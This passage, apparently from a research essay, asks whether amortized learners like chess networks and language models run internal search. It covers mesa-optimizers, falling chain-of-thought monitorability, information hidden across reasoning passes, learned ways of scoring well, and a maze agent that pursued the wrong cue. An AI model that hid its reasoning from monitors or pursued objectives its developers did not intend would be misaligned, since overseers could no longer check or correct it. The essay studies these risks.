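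Developers can also put the search outside the model. They can ask for a hundred answers to each question, score them with another model and return the best. Or they can train the model on the scores until its first answer is usually good, which spreads the computation used for search during training over all later questions. Sandmann and colleagues point out that developers already train reasoning models on the models' own successful chains of reasoning, so the results of one round of search change the model in ways that guide the next.

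Models may therefore come to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. These findings don't show whether the models search internally or have learned better shortcuts, as the chess networks did when they replaced much of Stockfish's search with a single pass.

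### Do amortized systems stay near their training data?

In a 2022 essay, Millidge argued that the two kinds of optimization carry different safety risks. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can do something completely unlike anything it did before, because it searches for whatever best meets its objective. An amortized optimizer only approximates the distribution of solutions in its data. If those solutions are harmless, Millidge argued, more computing power should make the system safer by helping it model them better. The main remaining danger would be faulty generalization, which Millidge expected to shrink predictably with scale. Millidge also thought sudden jumps in ability were much less likely than with a direct optimizer.

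The chess experiments give this some support. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network trained to copy moves. The network followed the rules of chess even in positions very unlike its training data. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the main pieces, and Horde, which gives one side a mass of pawns, it adapted its strategy only partly and did worse than programs that search. But against people on Lichess, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess. So the network generalized much further than a lookup table would, but less far than a search program given the new setup.

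Further training can also stay close to what a network already does. Miłosz and colleagues trained the Chessformer network through self-play without search, and its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In the newly solved puzzles, the right move had already ranked second or third. The training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. This is partly because the method penalized the network for dropping moves that the original rated highly, and did little to encourage other moves.

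But several readers of Millidge's essay doubted that staying near the data makes a system safe. One pointed out that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution. A perfect set of examples of how a superintelligent AI should behave would solve the problem, but nobody has one.

The reader who thought a learner with enough experience would match a direct optimizer also saw a safety problem, because the learner would pick up unwanted ways of scoring well too. Removing every example of these from the data might be as hard as stopping the direct optimizer from finding them. This objection is stronger now than in 2022, because developers train language models by reinforcement learning as well as on human text.

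A third asked why faulty generalization should be predictable. Scaling laws describe how a model's average error on data like its training data falls with scale, and nobody can list all the other kinds of data it might be given. A comparison by Miłosz and colleagues shows the problem within chess. A network that they trained further on puzzles alone made the largest gains at puzzles. Those gains alone would have suggested stronger play, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points.

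A system's past behaviour can also understate its abilities. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the shift away from safe play at one layer, their network's accuracy on ordinary puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4% without new training. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles for which no layer had previously found the answer. A small change inside a network, or an unusual input with a similar effect, might bring out abilities that its past behaviour doesn't show.

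Millidge's argument about a textbook from the year 2100 holds for a model that only predicts text. Developers also reward current models for correct answers and let them reason before answering. Such models have found new proofs. These models are hybrids of the kind Millidge thought most likely, so an argument about purely amortized systems applies only to part of what they do.

### Room for a search inside one pass

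Millidge also doubted that powerful mesa-optimizers (trained models that run their own search) would form within a single pass through the network. A direct optimizer usually repeats its steps many times and explores branches, but networks at the time had a fixed number of layers, could not loop within a pass, and had no special support for branching. Millidge was fairly uncertain about this view and said new designs might change it.

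One reader replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that networks without loops can compute a surprising variety of things. The reader added that language models are good at imitating people who pursue goals, so something close to search may happen inside them. Someone else answered that a large enough collection of heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

Leela's network supports both sides to some extent. It has no loops, yet it uses moves several steps ahead, and several candidates have pathways of their own. An exhaustive search is out of the question, though. With 30 legal moves in every position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied keeps 768 numbers for each of 64 squares in each of 15 layers, which makes

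$$768 \times 64 \times 15 = 737{,}280$$

numbers in all, fewer than one per sequence. It has to follow a few promising lines and ignore the rest. Human players do this too, so it is a limit on the kind of search that fits, and the limit loosens as networks grow. Millidge was right that the design makes search hard, but the look-ahead in a network of only 109 million parameters suggests that training will use whatever room there is.

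It is less clear that Leela's network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to compare options using an objective that it represents. The network does represent the chance of winning, but in the puzzles where late layers discard the right move, it doesn't base its choice on that chance. The Sokoban agent comes closer to meeting the definition because it repairs its plans until they lead boxes to targets, though no one has found a score inside it that ranks the plans.

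Millidge considered a second route, in which a mesa-optimizer forms across several passes and uses the text to carry information between them, perhaps in a hidden form. Ordinary search across passes is now common because models write out their reasoning. They usually compare answers by a standard taken from the user's request. A model that works through ten ways to fix a program is searching, but the search may end with the task, and it doesn't show that the model has a lasting objective of its own. Another reader expected people to build direct optimizers around language models by running them in loops with tools, and developers now do this routinely. The search in such a system is visible in the program, even if each step comes from an opaque network.

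### Training as the optimizer

Some writers have described language models as tables of circuits and suggested that training might do nearly all of the optimizing, which is the causal-origin account applied to networks. The finished model would then only apply the results, and the question would be whether the training process is the dangerous part.

For the chess network that copies Stockfish, the suggestion is mostly right, but "training" there covers two different searches. Stockfish searched for moves that would win. The training algorithm searched for parameter settings that would make the network match Stockfish's numbers, whether or not those numbers favored good moves. If Stockfish had been designed to lose, the same training would have produced a network that played to lose.

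The suggestion fails for systems that continue to search after training. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, tree search raised the Leela network's rating by 566 points without changing its parameters. A player should score only about 4% against an opponent that much stronger. The search relied on training for its estimates of which moves to try, but the improvement came after training. Similarly, a language model that answers correctly on its fiftieth written attempt has found that answer by searching after training.

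A network may be less safe after training than during it. A network that only learns to predict text affects nothing but its own parameters during training, and can act on the world only once someone uses it. In reinforcement learning, the model may also act during training, so both stages need care.

People also know more about the objective used in training than about the objective of any search the trained network runs. Developers choose the training loss or reward, even if it turns out to be a poor description of what they wanted. If the trained network runs its own search, nobody has written down the standard it uses to compare options, and that standard may not be the one its developers had in mind, as with the model that learned to look for green arrows in mazes.
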